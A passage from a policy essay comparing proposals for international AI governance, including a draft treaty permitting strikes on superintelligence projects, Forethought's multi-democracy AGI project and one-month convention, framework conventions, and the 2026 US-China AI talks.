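*Two-thirds of 15 = 10. If the five permanent members and one elected member stay away, only 9 are left.*

The great powers could therefore stop the Council together by boycotting it, as long as one elected member joined them.

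The rule on amendments is much stricter. Under Article XIV, every member must accept a change to the treaty's purposes or voting procedures, so even the smallest member could block one, as Rhode Island blocked the import tax in 1782. If the Council recommends the change, silence counts as consent after 90 days, so a government would have to object openly to block it rather than just neglect to ratify it. Technical limits are easier to alter. The agency's director can tighten them at once in an emergency, and a majority of the Council can make the change last beyond 30 days.

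Under the most unusual provision, a member with credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short. But it doesn't need anyone's permission, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. No state can veto enforcement because it doesn't depend on a vote, an idea the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants also had in 1946.

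Letting members attack data centres to enforce the treaty makes enforcement depend on military strength instead of votes. The United States could destroy a data centre in a small country, but hardly anyone could safely do the same to the United States or China. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but countries outside the treaty have made no such promise. The proposal relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers armed attacks, and training a model is not one. Governments also misjudge evidence, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

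The trade provisions are more practical. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. A member could leave on a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. This deals with the weakness of the Montreal Protocol's exit rule. A government determined to leave might still refuse to hand over the chips, and the other members would again have to decide whether to attack.

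The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state that negotiated the treaty would have to ratify it, so each could veto its entry into force. The drafters could easily add a clause to change this, but if any thirty countries could bring the treaty into force, they might acquire a right to stop American and Chinese projects without the means to do so.

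Supporters of the draft treaty would expect the Coalition's convention to fail after adoption, because its charter could enter into force while the leading AI powers stayed outside and kept developing AI. The Coalition used to answer that its shared AI lab would make other states strong enough to go ahead without the superpowers, and would eventually draw them in. That answer can't satisfy anyone who accepts the book's argument, because such a lab would break the draft treaty's limit on training.

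### An AI project run by democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) addresses a different risk, that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) might end up ruling the world. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The paper is an unfinished research note, and its recommendations are tentative. It describes how an AGI that speeds up research could quickly lead to superintelligence. The governing board of the project that built the AGI would decide whose instructions the system followed. If no rival caught up in time, that board would be a world government in practice.

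Forethought argues that if this is a serious possibility, it is better for several governments to run the first project than for one government or a company, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It says the members should be democracies and should set up the project under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after some years, as Intelsat's members did.

Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. Forethought rejects one vote per country because about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. It also rejects votes that follow population, because advanced AI might let a country increase its population very fast, for example by recognising digital minds as citizens. Under such a rule, a country that now has 1% of the world's people could take over the organisation:

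*Today: 80 million of 8,000 million = 1%. After it adds 8,000 million digital citizens: 8,080 of 16,000 million = 50.5%.*

This is a serious objection to the Coalition's plan to phase GDP out of its formula until only population counts. The Coalition could meet it by counting only human beings, not digital citizens, or by fixing the population figures at a certain date. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could become very unfair as countries grow at different rates. China's share of IMF votes has already fallen far behind its share of the world economy.

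Forethought's note sets neither the shares nor the threshold, so it leaves open whether the United States would have a veto. The choice of members would affect this as much as the formula. Suppose that only the United States, the EU's members and Japan joined, and that GDP at market prices and population counted equally, as in the Coalition's simplest formula. The American share would be:

*GDP: 25.5 ÷ (25.5 + 17.8 + 3.4) = 54.6%. Population: 4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 5.4 + 1.5) = 37.8%. Average: 46.2%.*

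In a convention of the whole world, the same formula gives the United States 14.9% of the votes. If China and India did not join, the United States alone could block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. This would make it much easier to win support for the project in Washington, but it would also let the United States stop the other governments from restraining it, which they were brought in to do.

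The design would make China the main holdout. Forethought is reluctant to give formal power to authoritarian governments, but expects outside countries to fear the project enough to steal the models, take shortcuts on safety or attack. It would therefore offer them large benefits and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty later. Those assurances would be difficult to give, because if the project could dominate the world, China would have to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce once the project succeeded. The United States asked the Soviet Union for similar trust in 1946.

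Forethought argues for leaving most of the world out partly because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power in a global democracy, and campaigning for one could lead it to build AGI alone. Forethought also argues that the largest gain comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person to a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This argument is unlikely to persuade the billions of people left without a vote, though it may fairly measure how many different moral views the project would take into account.

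Its last reason is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did. But the survey asked about national government, and people who approve of a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to control the world's AI.

On Forethought's view, the Coalition's convention would fail before it began, because the United States would refuse to attend. The Coalition's answers are to give rich countries extra votes and, in its earlier plan, to let the convention meet without the United States. Meeting without the United States wouldn't address Forethought's worry about an American project that goes ahead alone, because the convention would have no power over that project.

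### A one-month convention called by the United States

In a separate note, Forethought proposes a convention that would meet at a moment of obvious danger. Experts would agree in advance on signs of an approaching "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as drastically as farming or industry once did. They might look at AI test results, investment and economic growth, and a panel would decide when the signs had appeared. The United States would have promised beforehand to stop developing its most advanced AI for one month at that point and to hold the convention during the pause.

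Other countries could send delegates if they did not steal American models and also paused in a way others could check. The most important participants would be China and some European states. The delegates would draft several treaties on limits to AI, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. They could extend the month if needed.

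The foreign delegates would attend to "provide input", and the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". Forethought considered giving them more power but decided this would make the United States much less likely to agree. It compares the arrangement to the UN Charter, whose text it describes as almost entirely American. That description understates the bargaining with Stalin over the voting rule.

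The plan's main attraction is timing. Politicians can easily put off dealing with a threat that grows gradually, but a date on which the leading country stops work gives them something to act on. By then the danger should be clearer, and AI could help the delegates draft the text. Governments might also concede more to a distant convention than to one next month. A reader commenting on the note suggested an awkward reason for this, that some would sign because they didn't believe they would ever have to make the concessions.

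The United States would give up little if its lead were longer than a month. It would also have a selfish reason to call the convention, since rivals that expected to be shut out might steal its models, withhold equipment or attack. But if the lead were only a few months, even a short pause might seem to give up too much, and if progress took only days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late.

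The harder problem is that by the time the convention ends, the United States might be so far ahead that nobody could make it keep its promises. Forethought replies that the United States might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could require all further development to go through an international project. The second answer is better because the project would give other countries some control over the technology itself.

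Ratification would also be slow, judging by the US Senate's handling of the test-ban treaty and the Law of the Sea Convention. Even if a convention drafted good treaties in a month, the race could resume while parliaments considered them. The Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and this plan would almost certainly need such a clause. It would also need Congress to agree beforehand.

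Like the Coalition, Forethought wants delegates to meet briefly and write rules for a technology that existing institutions can't manage. Forethought would expect the Coalition's version to fail because that version gives other countries too much power for the United States to accept. The best reply is an argument Guerreschi made in January 2025 about a treaty between the two superpowers. He wrote that countries will not obey strict bans and inspections that they did not help to write. At Forethought's convention, those countries could give their views but could not change the text without American agreement.

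### A broad convention first and protocols later

Under a framework convention, states first ratify a general treaty that sets aims and broad duties and creates a regular conference of the members. They add the details later in protocols, which each state can accept or refuse. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is a protocol to an earlier and much vaguer convention on the ozone layer.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention the most practical form for an AI treaty. They build on a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for a framework convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce its severe global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. One of its protocols would deal with risks to public safety and security.

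The method leaves every veto in place but gives a reluctant government less reason to use one at the start. The government can join the convention, which requires little of it, and refuse the strict protocol. Joining gives it a seat in the later talks. Small countries also benefit, because a few powerful states have a harder time choosing new negotiating partners for each subject and leaving the rest out.

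Villalobos and Maas worry that without such a treaty, the United States and its allies might agree on rules for safe models that protect their own lead. China might then organise a rival treaty for the developing countries they had excluded. A government can also reject a treaty because others wrote it. India has stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, as Brazil did until 2022, partly because neither had helped negotiate it.

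The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention makes exceptions for national security and defence. A country outside the original group can join only if all the existing parties agree, so each party has a veto over new members. A convention meant for the whole world would have to avoid that rule.

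A framework convention can attract many members, but its duties are weak. A government can keep a vague promise to reduce the risks of AI while doing very little, and the protocols meant to add stricter duties may take decades. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. Two biodiversity protocols followed their parent convention after ten and twenty-one years. The method can work quickly, as when the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent convention, but governments had signed both ozone treaties within three years and largely knew what they wanted to control. States often choose a framework convention because they disagree, and that disagreement then delays the protocols.

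Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to reduce the delay. The first treaty would impose firm bans and require immediate inspections wherever states already agreed, perhaps on systems likely to escape their makers' control. It would also list the protocols members had to negotiate, set deadlines for them, and could make access to markets or the benefits of AI depend on compliance.

The deadlines would help less than they seem to, because states required to negotiate could still refuse to agree. The trade conditions are more promising because they would make staying out costly, even for a state that kept every formal right to refuse. The hybrid also brings back the original difficulty, since more serious duties in the first treaty would give a powerful state more reason to block it or stay out. The countries most willing to accept a ban on the most dangerous systems may be those that would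 never have built them anyway.

On this view, the Coalition is wrong to ask governments for a complete institution, with a lab and enforcement powers, while they still disagree about what AI will do. A single detailed treaty written under pressure might also lock in bad rules, because treaties are so hard to amend. Guerreschi would reply that bodies which need unanimity cannot propose what the situation requires. The climate conferences, which work by consensus, give his argument some support. The Coalition also plans periodic reviews of its charter, but these would help only if the voting rule let members change the charter.

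### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They have agreed to talk about AI and have agreed more loosely on a principle for its military use, but they have not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

The U.S. and China had just held their first AI dialogue when Xi arrived in Washington in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Both governments then published nearly identical statements of the results, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session due by November, and promised a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement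 uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are less clear. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picked its own target in a small raid would break the first rule but not the second.

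Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it.

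| Date in 2026 | What the governments agreed or announced | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written statements by both |
| September | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Written statements by both |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |
| November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | News report of the talks |

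Trump also told the other Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position was bad news for the Coalition, which had spent the year trying to persuade him to lead a treaty. The contrast with Xi gives some support to Guerreschi's view that Trump is the main obstacle. But Xi's appeal required no concession from him, and nobody has yet reported that he offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

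The two countries are also still competing hard. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between this race and a rule on human control of weapons, and he may be right. But a treaty that limited the models themselves would conflict with it, since the leading side would have to stop using its advantage.

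### The case for starting with two countries, and the case against

Any treaty that restrains the most advanced AI needs American and Chinese consent, so it makes sense to find out early what the two would accept. They can trade directly, for example chips for inspections, without first settling how to weight other countries' votes. The voting rule hardly matters between them, because with one vote each, any majority is unanimous. Each government keeps all three vetoes (over the text, its entry into force and its enforcement), and either can respond to a violation by ending the agreement.

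The Cold War gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and that August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Washington and Moscow limited their missile launchers in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to scrap most of their medium-range missiles. The same two governments had failed to agree in 1946, but by 1963 both had the bomb and neither had to accept permanent inferiority. The hotline alone did not cause the later treaties, and the new AI channel may not lead to further agreements.

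Two powers can also write a treaty that nearly everyone joins. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. Other countries obtained promises of eventual disarmament and help with peaceful nuclear energy. To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states, which it achieved in 1970. It now has about 190 parties.

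On this view, the Coalition's original convention would fail when the finished text reached Washington and Beijing, because neither government had negotiated it. The Coalition can no longer say much against this argument, since Guerreschi accepted it when he turned to Trump and Xi in 2026.

The other states' best objection is that the superpowers might negotiate everyone's future in their own favour. They could ban projects larger than their own, or require safety checks that only their companies could afford, and present this as a safety treaty. India considers the NPT discriminatory and has never joined it, and it built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel also built them without joining, while North Korea withdrew and then tested a bomb. France and China rejected the 1963 test ban and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

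A few countries could do a great deal about an unfair AI treaty, though most could do little at first. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan supply machines and chips that the agreement would have to track, and India or a European group might later build an advanced system. The NPT suggests that many states will accept an unequal treaty if they get something in return, but that a few important ones will not. Those few would matter as much as the superpowers if one more AI project could cause a catastrophe.

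Washington and Beijing could reduce the risk by agreeing on the main limits between themselves and then letting other states change the draft before anyone signed it, as happened with the NPT. Trump and Xi could next discuss AI in person in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. India, Brazil and Japan are also members of the G20.
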